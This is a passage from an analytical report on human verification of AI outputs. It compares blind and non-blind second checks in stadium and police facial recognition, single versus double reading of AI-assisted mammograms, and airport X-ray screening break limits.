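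The same thing happens with faces. Hua and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more likely to say "match" when a supposed partner had already said so, whether the partner was a person or a computer. Kokje and colleagues summarise what appears to be the same experiment, reporting that participants rated other people's judgement as the least trustworthy source of advice, but that the source made no difference to how well they performed. A guard may therefore sincerely but wrongly believe that colleagues' opinions don't influence their decisions.

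### Blind verification and what it costs

Blind verification means the second checker doesn't know what the first one concluded. In a fingerprint laboratory, the second examiner receives the two prints without the first examiner's notes or markings. At the stadium, the second guard would see the two photographs without the words "confirmed by supervisor".

An ordinary second check saves time largely because the second guard doesn't repeat all the work, but hiding the first guard's decisions from the second removes much of that saving. In the example of 1,000 alerts, the first guard confirms 225, of which 135 are false and 90 true. If the second guard checks only those, the two make 1,225 checks, which take about ten hours at thirty seconds each. But a guard who receives only confirmed alerts soon works out that the first guard confirmed them all, so hiding the decisions achieves nothing.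 For blinding to work, the second guard would also have to check some alerts that the first rejected, which takes more time.

The second guard's check is blind only if it includes alerts the first guard rejected. If both guards check everything, they make 2,000 checks, which take nearly seventeen hours. As a compromise, the second guard can check all the confirmed alerts and an equal number of rejected ones, which brings the total to 1,450 checks and about twelve hours. The second guard then knows only that the first guard confirmed half of the alerts in this mix.

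Blinding also requires someone, or some software, to hold back the first answer. In a small control room, the second guard may hear the first one say "that's him" before either has pressed a button. The club also loses the benefit of discussion that Dowsett and Burton found. It could recover part of that benefit by having both guards record an answer before they talk, and then discuss only the alerts on which they disagree. The more senior guard may talk the other into confirming, so the record should keep both first answers, and it would be safer if discussion could cancel a confirmation but not create one.

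The largest limitation of blinding is that it does not help with near-doubles. If the faces in the two photographs look alike, a guard who doesn't know the first answer will be fooled as easily as one who does. In the earlier example, the guards in separate rooms were already blind to each other's answers, and they still confirmed 6.25 per cent of false matches. A different picture would help more. White and colleagues point out that photographs of one face vary a lot, which suggests giving the second guard another frame from the video, in which the man near gate 4 has turned his head or walked out of the shadow. The club could do this easily, since the camera has been recording him all along.

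Full blinding is probably impractical for a club with one guard on a quiet night. It is easier to justify where a mistake can lead to an arrest, and where the checker has hours rather than seconds to decide.

### When each checker relies on the other

A second guard can also make the first less careful, because a quick glance may seem good enough when a colleague will look too. Gaube and colleagues warned of this diffusion of responsibility in hiring.

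The damage depends on how much less careful the guards become and how correlated their errors are. One careful guard wrongly confirms 15 per cent of false matches. If two guards' errors are unrelated, each would have to wrongly confirm more than 39 per cent before the pair did worse than that one guard, because 0.39² is about 0.15. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, the threshold is only 24 per cent. A guard who is ten hours into a shift and has a colleague to fall back on might well become that careless.

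A flight-simulation study suggests that the benefit of a second person can disappear. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone, all using an automated aid that sometimes failed. The crews were just as likely as individuals to follow the aid when other instruments contradicted it, and just as likely to miss a problem that it didn't report. But the crews shared one task and could talk, so the result may not apply to guards who answer separately.

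The usual reply is that responsibility diffuses because nobody can tell who did what, and that recording each person's judgement separately prevents this. If the log records that guards A and B each confirmed the match, neither can claim to have left it to the other. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), another study by Skitka's group, provides some support for this. People held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias.

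However, a name in a log creates accountability only if someone checks the log. A guard who has pressed "confirm" four thousand times and never heard back has little reason to think the record matters. Feedback is also hard to give, because the club often never finds out whether a match was right, especially if the steward just turned the man away.

The club could deal with both problems by using test alerts, as AESIA's "forced error" mode does. Suppose it adds 200 known false matches to the season's alerts, and each guard wrongly confirms 30 of them, or 15 per cent. If their errors were unrelated, both guards would confirm the same false match only four or five times. If they both confirm the same 17, ρ is about 0.5, and the second guard is catching far fewer of the first guard's errors than an independent guard would. The club could then hide the score from one guard, or give that guard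 a different photograph, and run the test again.

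## How police forces check facial recognition matches

Police in Detroit, London and the Netherlands have people check facial recognition matches, although the EU's two-person rule doesn't apply in Detroit or London and won't bind the Dutch police before December 2027. Detroit requires two examiners and a supervisor to approve a match, and the Dutch police have three experts examine one. In London, a single officer can decide to stop someone after a match.

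### Three wrongful arrests in Detroit

After a theft from a Detroit shop in 2018, facial recognition software wrongly matched a picture from the shop's video with Robert Williams's driving-licence photograph. The police arrested him in January 2020. The city later agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

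No policy required the police to check that match, because Detroit had no facial recognition policy at the time, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a page by the ACLU, which represented Williams. Two other people had a chance to stop the arrest. A security contractor picked Williams's photograph from a lineup, but had seen the thief only on video. A magistrate then issued the arrest warrant, but the lawsuit alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by omitting information from the application.

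The police arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019, also before the first policy, the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019), took effect that September. Oliver and Williams sued the same detective.

The third case happened despite a policy on checking matches. In February 2023 the police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The 2019 policy already required analysts to verify a match and a supervisor to approve it, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2023), a revised version from August 2023, also requires a second examiner. It doesn't list that step among its changes, so the step was presumably in force when the police searched for the carjacker. If staff followed these steps, two examiners and a supervisor all accepted a false match.

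The detective could still have caught the mistake. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that the detective knew witnesses hadn't described a pregnant carjacker, but didn't go back to ask them about it. The victim also saw a lineup with the photograph the software had matched. The police chief said this broke department policy and compared it to putting "a suspect's twin in a lineup".

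Lineups built on facial recognition leads led to every wrongful arrest involving this technology in Detroit, according to ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. The software searches a database for the face most like the culprit's, and a witness then has to choose between that lookalike and several people who look less like the culprit. The witness is therefore likely to repeat the software's mistake, even though the identification seems to be separate evidence.

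### What Detroit requires now

The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) contains Williams's settlement, which sets a procedure the police must follow. A detective may request a search only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or a serious home invasion. An examiner must reject the request if the picture is too poor. Otherwise, the examiner searches a database that includes mug shots. A second examiner and a supervisor must agree with any lead, and all three sign it. Two commanding officers must also approve in writing before an arrest, so five people can stop the process.

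None of the five has to work blind. In its slides, the Detroit Police Department (2024) describes the second analyst as reviewing the first one's results, only when the first has found a possible candidate. The rules for photo lineups are stricter. The officer who shows the photos must not know who the suspect is, to avoid giving the witness a hint, whereas the second examiner of a facial recognition match knows from the start what the first one concluded.

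Most of these signatures were required before the settlement, since the August 2023 revision added the two commanders. The settlement mainly changed the evidence requirements. The police can no longer arrest someone on a facial recognition lead plus a lineup identification, and need further independent evidence, such as DNA. Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that there is independent evidence against the suspect, and the lineup can't include an image that came from facial recognition. Only people who saw the suspect in person count as witnesses, which would have excluded the contractor in Williams's case.

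The examiners must also disclose how many other photographs of the same person are in the database, and when each was taken. This could expose a weak match. If the database holds six photographs of a man and the software returned only the oldest, a defence lawyer would want to know why it did not return the other five.

Detroit's police ran nine searches in 2025, 91 per cent fewer than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, which attributes part of the fall to the settlement. At that volume, having a second examiner check each match adds almost no work. We can't tell from the fall how many wrongful arrests the rules prevented, or how many crimes went unsolved because detectives didn't bother to ask for a search.

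### Three experts in the Netherlands

The Dutch police search stored photographs with CATCH, which the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists as high-risk AI in *CATCH (Central Automatic TeChnology for Recognition of Persons)*. *Vakbijlage Gelaatsvergelijking* (Politie, 2024) describes the force's method.

One or two experts first decide whether the image is good enough to use. In 2024 detectives submitted 2,022 images, of which 884 were usable, according to Security Management's *Meer gezichten herkend van onbekende verdachten*. An expert then runs the search and looks through the software's list of candidates, seeing only faces and reference numbers. If the expert finds a possible match, two other experts each compare the two faces feature by feature, and the first expert takes no further part. Three people must see a resemblance before the detectives get a name. The justice minister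 described the same number of people and order of steps to parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) en Mutluer (PvdA)* (2023).

If the first expert finds nobody, a second expert repeats the review without using the first one's findings. The EU rule has no equivalent.

Suppose each expert, like each guard in the stadium example, accepts 15 per cent of false matches and 90 per cent of true ones, and their errors are unrelated. The opening stage, with a second look whenever the first finds nothing, lets through 99 per cent of true matches and about 28 per cent of false ones. The two detailed comparisons reduce those figures to 80 per cent and 0.6 per cent. Two experts who simply had to agree would accept 81 per cent of true matches and 2.25 per cent of false ones, so the Dutch order accepts almost as many true matches and far fewer false ones. Real experts should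 do better than the guards, though their errors won't be entirely unrelated.

The two experts who make the detailed comparison don't know which case they are working on, who the other expert is, or what the other concluded. This is much closer to blind verification than Detroit's procedure is. But it isn't fully blind, because the experts receive a pair of photographs only after somebody has suggested a match, and neither of the Dutch descriptions mentions mixing in pairs known to show different people.

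The Dutch also have a rule for disagreement. Each expert chooses one of five conclusions:

1. There are many indications that the faces belong to different people.
2. There are indications that they belong to the same person.
3. There are many indications that they belong to the same person.
4. The material neither confirms nor excludes a match.
5. The images are too poor.

If the two answers are close, the more cautious one becomes the joint result. For example, "many indications" and "indications" of a match become "indications", while "indications" and "neither confirms nor excludes" become "neither confirms nor excludes". If the answers are far apart, a manager or lead specialist checks whether anyone broke the procedure. If nobody did, the most cautious conclusion stands. Otherwise, two new experts start again, and if their answers are also far apart, the most cautious conclusion stands.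 The police therefore can't keep asking more experts until two of them say yes, although the text of the EU rule seems to permit this.

Even an agreed match is only a lead, and the police can't use the report as direct evidence.

The 884 usable images produced 499 matches in 2024. If each match took three expert reviews and each of the other 385 images took two, the experts did 2,267 reviews, or about nine per working day. The true figure is somewhat higher, because some possible matches fail at the detailed stage. The team is small for a national police force, and a force with many more searches would need a larger one.

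### One officer in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) also use facial recognition live. Software compares the face of everyone who walks past the cameras with a watchlist of about 18,000 people and alerts nearby officers to a possible match. A person walking at a normal pace covers about 40 metres in thirty seconds, so the officers have to decide quickly.

An officer on the street makes the decision about a match. The *IE Facial Recognition Policy* of Immigration Enforcement, a part of the Home Office that takes its definitions from police practice, describes a human assessment by an "engagement officer". The system's operator helps "as needed", so a second opinion is optional. In practice, the second check is often a conversation in which the officer can ask for a name and look at a bank card. This is probably a better check than looking at the photographs again, but innocent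 people who are wrongly matched have to go through it.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records the force's live facial recognition deployments. Its rows from 6 January to 16 October add up to 295 deployments, about 2,880 alerts, about 1,500 arrests and 17 confirmed false alerts, although a few rows contain obvious errors. About one alert in 170 was confirmed false. Another 50 or so are listed as "true" but "unconfirmed", presumably because officers never established who the person was, so the real number of false alerts could be higher.

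The false alert rates in the Met's log are much lower than the share of alerts that were false, because the Met divides by the number of faces scanned. On 9 January in Croydon, one of nine alerts was false, or about 11 per cent, but the log gives a rate of 0.01 per cent. The log's rate is useful to someone deciding whether to walk past the camera, but an officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false.

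Even so, the software makes far fewer mistakes than was assumed in the stadium example. In Ilford on 6 January, it compared 18,285 faces with 16,843 records, or about 308 million pairs, without a false alert. At one error per million pairs, it would have produced about 300 false alerts.

The log has no column for staff, so it doesn't show how many officers shared the alerts. Alerts were few, averaging ten per deployment of about five hours, or two an hour. The busiest deployment, in Croydon in April, produced 18 in just under two and a half hours, or one every eight minutes.

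One officer's judgement doesn't stop every mistake. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the system wrongly flagged ten people between September 2024 and September 2025, eight of them Black. Officers stopped six of the ten and arrested none. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that live facial recognition led to 962 arrests in the same period. Ten people are too few to measure racial bias reliably, but the fact that eight were Black is a good reason to investigate it.

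The Metropolitan Police has more time when it searches stored images, but its procedure is looser than the Dutch one. Under its policy for these searches, one trained user sees the candidates ranked with their similarity scores and decides whether to pass one on. An investigating officer then reviews the match for accuracy, according to the British government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. Two people therefore check the match, but the second knows that the first chose to pass it on.

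The UK has no dedicated statute on police use of facial recognition, though the Home Office opened a consultation on one in December 2025. In April 2026 a court ruled that the Met's live facial recognition policy complies with human rights law, according to Police Professional's *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR* (2026). One claimant, the youth worker Shaun Thompson, said the system had wrongly identified him as a suspect outside London Bridge station. By June the Met was planning fixed cameras in the West End and Soho, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch wanted it to wait until Parliament had legislated, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

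| | Detroit | Netherlands (CATCH) | London, live alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks first? | An examiner | An expert | An officer on the street |
| Who looks next? | A second examiner, then a supervisor | Two other experts, separately | The operator, if needed |
| Is the later look blind? | No requirement | Neither expert sees the other's result | No requirement |
| Who can stop the process? | Either examiner, the supervisor or, before an arrest, either of two commanders | Either of the two later experts | The officer |
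| What may police do with a match? | Investigate further; an arrest needs independent evidence | Investigate further | Approach the person |

### Whether two checks are too many for the police

The EU rule lets a law exempt the police from the requirement for two checks where it would be disproportionate. The public argument in Britain is mostly about whether to use live cameras at all, so it bears only indirectly on whether a second check is disproportionate. Metropolitan Police commissioner Mark Rowley argues in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that the technology is highly accurate and takes dangerous people off the streets, including suspects in rape and child abuse cases. Someone who holds that view would expect a second check to lose suspects and prevent very few errors. Big Brother Watch objects in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition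 cameras at London stations* (2026) that it is unfair to put innocent people through intrusive identity checks. On that view, each wrongful stop matters even if the cameras lead to many arrests.

The case for a general exemption for stored images is weak. Police don't have to act before a suspect walks away, and the Dutch police already do more than the rule requires, with about nine reviews a day. A more serious objection to the rule is that a second examiner may not help much. Detroit apparently required one before Woodruff's arrest, but the police lacked independent evidence and the detective didn't follow up an obvious discrepancy. That is a reason to add a rule requiring independent evidence, like Detroit's, but it doesn't make two checks disproportionate.

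Having two people check a match is harder with live alerts, where the usual concern is delay, but both people can look at the same time. The Metropolitan Police's fixed cameras already have staff monitoring them remotely and officers on the ground. If an alert reached both at once and each had to press a button, the check would take only as long as the slower response. At two alerts an hour, neither would be overwhelmed.

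The main drawback is that the second person will sometimes reject a correct match. If that happened with one true match in twenty, the Met would have lost about 48 arrests in the year it made 962, while preventing at most six mistaken stops. The second person might not have prevented all six, because a strict threshold leaves the most convincing lookalikes. If those 48 people included rape suspects, a legislature could reasonably call the requirement disproportionate.

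That calculation depends on nearly all alerts being true, which isn't the case everywhere. In *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, Liang (2026) reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. A second check there would have prevented no arrests and might have spared the person who was falsely matched. If a force lowered its threshold to catch more suspects, it would also get more false alerts, and a second check would be more useful.

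The calculation also assumes that a stop is a minor harm. That is more plausible for a two-minute conversation than for an arrest, and the EU rule doesn't distinguish between them. A national law could let one officer approach a person after a live alert, provided that the force publishes its false alerts and keeps them rare, but still require a second person to confirm the match before an arrest. By then the suspect is standing in front of the officers, so a second check would take a minute or two.

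## Breast cancer screening with one reader or two

In breast screening, either reader can raise a suspicion, so the second reader mainly finds cancers that the first has missed. This is nearly the opposite of the second checker's purpose under the EU's two-person rule, where that person can only block an action.

### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for breast X-rays, called mammograms, typically every two years. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every woman's images, which is called double reading. If they disagree, they discuss the case or a third radiologist settles it. The clinic calls the woman back for more tests if the suspicion remains. In the United States, one reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

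The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) suggest double reading because it finds more cancers. In three studies that the guidelines pool, two readers found 83 per cent of cancers and one reader found 75 per cent. From a larger set of studies, the guidelines estimate that adding a second reader leads to 37 more cancers found, 48 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) and 443 more false positives (women called back who don't have cancer) per 100,000 mammograms. Of the panel's 20 voting members, ten called the benefit small and nine called it moderate. Most of the studies used film X-rays, which digital images have since replaced.

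One reading takes 33 to 48 seconds on average, according to the same guidelines. A second reading of 100,000 mammograms therefore takes radiologists about 900 to 1,300 hours, or 25 to 36 hours for each extra cancer found, not counting meetings about disagreements. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

The benefit also depends on who the readers are. In the Dutch study *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, second readers found 37 cancers that the first readers had missed, and two of the eight radiologists, both breast specialists, found 25 of these. The Commission's panel noted that double reading helps more when readers are inexperienced. When both read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, it increases false positives.

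Unlike the AI Act, the European Commission's breast screening guidelines suggest a workload for each person, which as of July 2026 was between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year per reader. At 40 seconds each, even 11,000 mammograms take only about 122 hours, so the range is little help in judging how long a radiologist can safely read without a break.

### How the MASAI trial worked

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether one radiologist could read most mammograms if AI chose which ones needed two. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

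Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists could see the risk score from the start. The radiologist first read the images without further help and then, for scores of 8 and above, switched on marks that the software had placed around suspicious areas. Radiologists made every final decision and could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues. Their instructions were to call back women in the riskiest 1 per cent unless the software had obviously raised a false alarm.

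When two people read a scan, in either group, the second could see the first reader's conclusion. This is normal in that part of Sweden, but it means the second reading wasn't independent. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that readers who can't see each other's conclusions find more cancers and call back more women. MASAI may therefore have compared the AI with a weaker form of double reading than some other countries use.

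### What the trial found

The results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which covers two years of follow-up. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

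| | AI, with one or two readers | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The reading workload fell by 44 per cent in both the interim results for the first 80,000 women and the full trial. Lång and colleagues estimated that the interim reduction alone saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's time.

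Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 per cent more, so the AI group narrowly passed.

The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer were diagnosed in the next two years. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may well help, but others might never have harmed the woman. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues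 found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which are the least likely to become dangerous.

### Whether one reader is as good as two

MASAI can't show that one radiologist is as good as two, because it changed several things at once. AI software sorted the mammograms, displayed a risk score and marked suspicious areas, and one radiologist instead of two read most of the mammograms. The net gain of 76 detected cancers could mean that the software added 76 and removing the second readers lost none, or that the software added 96 and removing them lost 20. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with AI, and ideally another in which one radiologist worked without it.

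Other studies have made parts of that comparison. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, PRAIM, which covered about 460,000 women in Germany's screening programme. Two radiologists read every mammogram, so PRAIM did not test single reading. In the AI group, one or both radiologists used the software. That group's detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without AI, and a similar share of women were called back. The software may therefore help find more cancers even when two radiologists still read each mammogram.

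PRAIM is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it mainly for mammograms it had already labelled normal and switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers had to correct for this statistically. Before the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0.

AI-STREAM, a Korean study, compared single readers with and without AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports detection rates of 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.01 without. It also describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. One radiologist with AI found about 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists did. This is better evidence that software can do a second reader's job, but it doesn't show that a second person adds nothing once the software is in use. The review advises against pooling these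 trials with MASAI, because they addressed different questions.

After Denmark's screening programme introduced AI into routine use, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent, and the reading workload fell by a third, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If workload means the number of readings, about two thirds of the mammograms had only one reader. Other things may have changed over the same period, so these results may not be entirely due to AI.

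The single reader's experience may also matter. Of the 16 radiologists in MASAI, 14 had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone. A clinic with newer staff might lose more by giving up the second reader.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent for the moderately experienced and from 82.3 to 45.5 per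 cent for the most experienced.

These figures are alarming for anyone planning to rely on one reader, though the experiment was harsher than clinical practice. The AI's suggestions were wrong nearly a third of the time, and a wrong grade does not always mean a missed cancer. More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. A second radiologist who saw the same suggestion might easily have made the same mistake.

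Radiologists often overrule the software when it raises an alarm. In MASAI, they called back only 38.9 per cent of the women in the riskiest group, although they were told to call back all but the obvious false alarms. In PRAIM, the software showed a warning only after a radiologist had judged a suspicious mammogram to be normal. Radiologists saw 2,233 such warnings and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Some of the warnings they rejected may have been right, but they clearly weren't accepting warnings automatically.

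We know much less about false reassurance, which matters more for single reading. PRAIM's radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the software had labelled normal and 30 seconds on those without a label. They still found 20 cancers among about 155,000 "normal" examinations, but nobody yet knows how many they missed. Spending less time on the "normal" cases is sensible if they really are easy, but we would also expect automation bias to shorten reading times. People are in any case worse at spotting things that rarely appear.

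MASAI's researchers wanted some of this effect, so they showed radiologists the risk score to make them slower to suspect cancer in low-risk women and quicker to suspect it in high-risk women. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". A computer simulation, *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, found that automation bias improved results for single readers but worsened them for multiple readers. This is probably because a lone reader gains by deferring to software that is usually right, while several readers who all defer to it lose the benefit of separate opinions. Lång and colleagues nevertheless warn that good trial results could lead radiologists to rely on the AI too much over time.

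An older kind of computer aid also did well in a trial. In that trial, by Gilbert and colleagues (2008), one reader with the aid found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06, according to *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. The single readers called back slightly more women, 3.9 per cent against 3.4. Later studies found that such aids increased false positives and costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that their use in screening "could ultimately not be justified". Modern software is much better, but one successful trial still isn't enough to show how well single reading will work in ordinary clinics.

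### Assigning the second reader by risk

MASAI suggests that the number of checkers could vary with risk, with one person for every case and a second for the riskiest. The idea predates modern AI. Von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammography*, asked whether one reader might be enough for women with low breast density, whose cancers are easier to see. Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, considered using two readers for a woman's first screening and one for later ones. A risk score sorts cases much more finely than breast density or screening round does.

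The interim results show why this can be efficient. Screening found 208 cancers among the 2,875 women with a score of 10, about one for every 14 women, and 36 among the 36,815 women with lower scores, about one in 1,000. Suppose a second reader finds 8 per cent more cancers than one reader alone, the average in the Commission's 2019 guidelines. A programme would then find one extra cancer for about every 190 second readings in the high-risk group, and one for about every 12,800 in the rest. The true gain among low-risk women could be larger if a reassuring score makes the only reader careless, but it would have to be nearly 70 times larger to match the gain per second reading in the high-risk group.

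Under MASAI's method, the number of readers can differ between women whose mammograms go through the same software, whereas Canada's directive varies human involvement from one system to another. MASAI's approach fits the AI Act's requirement that oversight be "commensurate with the risks" rather well, although Article 14 doesn't require anyone to make that judgement case by case.

Official advice on single reading is divided. In July 2026 the European Commission's guidelines still suggested against replacing double reading with single reading plus AI, and suggested adding AI to double reading instead. They rated the certainty of the evidence for both suggestions as very low. New Italian guidelines suggest letting AI select which mammograms get one reader and which get two, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*. The two positions conflict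 less than they seem to, because the Commission compared one reader with two, while the Italian proposal keeps two for some women. The Italian guidelines also advise against replacing the second reader with AI. Alexander Katalinic, one of PRAIM's researchers, goes further. He told AuntMinnieEurope that it is justifiable to dispense with human double reading when using AI. PRAIM offers limited support for that, since two people read every mammogram in it.

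A British trial involving 700,000 women at 30 sites is examining how best to use AI in screening, according to *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?* in ESMO Daily Reporter.

### Whether the risk score is reliable

An obvious weakness of the method is that the AI system helps decide how much human oversight it gets. If the software wrongly gives a woman with cancer a score of 2, she loses the second reader, and the remaining reader sees a score that suggests she has no cancer. Under ordinary double reading, a software error would not remove a reader or show one a misleading score.

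*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives an idea of how often this could happen. Of the 949 cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening, 92.7 per cent had the top score of 10. Only 40 per cent of the 305 interval cancers did, but two radiologists had also failed to catch these, and many may not have been visible on the mammogram. The most relevant cases are the 69 cancers found at screening that scored below 10, because only one radiologist would have read those mammograms under MASAI's rules. In 21 of the 69 cases, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the cancer. If one of the two had been removed at random, the programme would have missed about half of the 21, or roughly 1 per cent of all the cancers it found, though the software's marks might have helped the remaining radiologist catch some of them.

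The threshold also needs monitoring. Transpara's makers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but in MASAI only 7.2 per cent got a 10, so about a quarter fewer women than expected had two readers. Different X-ray machines, different patients or a software update could also shift the scores. During PRAIM, the software's developer updated its AI models three times. Lång and colleagues say that clinics using such systems need to monitor the algorithm's performance, and they are keeping MASAI's mammograms so that researchers can test new versions on cases with known outcomes.

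Checking a sample of low-risk cases is of limited use. If the clinic had sent a random 5 per cent of the single-read mammograms in the interim results to a second radiologist, those 1,840 or so examinations would, at the rate above, have contained about two cancers that the first reader had already found, and quite possibly none that the reader had missed. The clinic would learn more from the cancer registry, which shows who later developed an interval cancer, but this takes two years. In the meantime, it can at least track how many women get each score and investigate when the proportions change. It also needs a rule for examinations the software can't process. In MASAI, these had the standard double reading.

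Few other users of AI could check a risk score this well. A biopsy or a registry eventually shows whether a woman had cancer, whereas an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. In face recognition, using the similarity score to decide which matches get a second check could send the second checker to the wrong cases. The lookalikes most likely to fool a guard also get high scores, so a football club that asked for a second opinion only on doubtful matches could leave those lookalikes to a single guard.

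## Airport X-ray screening and the limit on continuous watching

Under EU law, airport screeners, the security staff who look for weapons and bombs in X-ray images of baggage, must normally take a break after 20 minutes. None of the rules and working practices described so far limits how long an overseer may work without a break.

### What the airport rule requires

The EU's detailed rules for airport security, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998, limit how long screeners may review X-ray images without a break. Under the January 2023 version (European Commission, 2023), people who screen cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then stop reviewing images for at least ten minutes. The same limit applies to hold baggage and cargo. Two later amendments, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (European Commission, 2025)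 and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (European Commission, 2026), leave it unchanged.

The word "normally" gives airports some leeway, for example if a screener falls ill mid-shift. The limit also applies only when there is "an uninterrupted flow of images". A screener at a small airport who sees a bag every few minutes could therefore sit at the screen all morning, although the regulation doesn't specify how long a gap must be to interrupt the flow.

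During the ten minutes, screeners can rest or do any work other than reviewing images. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, gives examples such as telling passengers how to prepare their bags or searching bags by hand. At a busy checkpoint the limit wastes little staff time, because somebody has to do those jobs anyway. It wastes more when an airport moves its screeners to a quiet room elsewhere in the building, because they have to walk to and from the checkpoint. Airports with such remote rooms would like longer watches.

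The regulation limits the length of each watch but not the total for the day. In an eight-hour shift, a screener could do sixteen watches, a total of five hours and twenty minutes of looking at images. The regulation also doesn't set the number of screeners. For cabin and hold baggage, it requires a supervisor to ensure "optimum team composition".

### How attention declines during a watch

Buser reports that the 20-minute limit probably came from laboratory research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. The only evidence for this is a conversation with an airport security expert, but the figure fits the research.

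The best-known experiment is the psychologist Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948 after the Royal Air Force asked for research on how well people keep up their attention during a long watch. Mackworth had people watch a pointer move in steps around a dial for two hours and report its rare unusual jumps. After half an hour, they detected about 10 per cent fewer jumps, and their performance then declined slowly for the rest of the session. Short breaks restored it. Having to listen for a telephone as well made it worse, so control-room guards who also answer the phone may miss more.

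Later studies mostly found a decline within the first 15 to 30 minutes, and within five in difficult tasks. Psychologists disagree about the cause, and the disagreement affects what an employer should do:

- Underload theory blames boredom. People's minds wander because too little happens, so giving them more to do should help.
- Resource theory holds that attention runs out with use. People need breaks, and they should tire faster when the work is busier.
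- Dynamic-allocation resource theory, which Rubinstein proposed in 2020 for inspection work, holds that people save effort without deciding to. They speed up and report fewer targets.

Screening differs from the clock test in two ways that might make the decline smaller. Someone who looked away from Mackworth's dial for a second could miss a jump, but a screener has to declare each bag safe or suspicious, so a second's distraction usually only delays the answer. Screeners also find forgotten water bottles fairly often, even if they never see a bomb.

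### Why people miss rare targets

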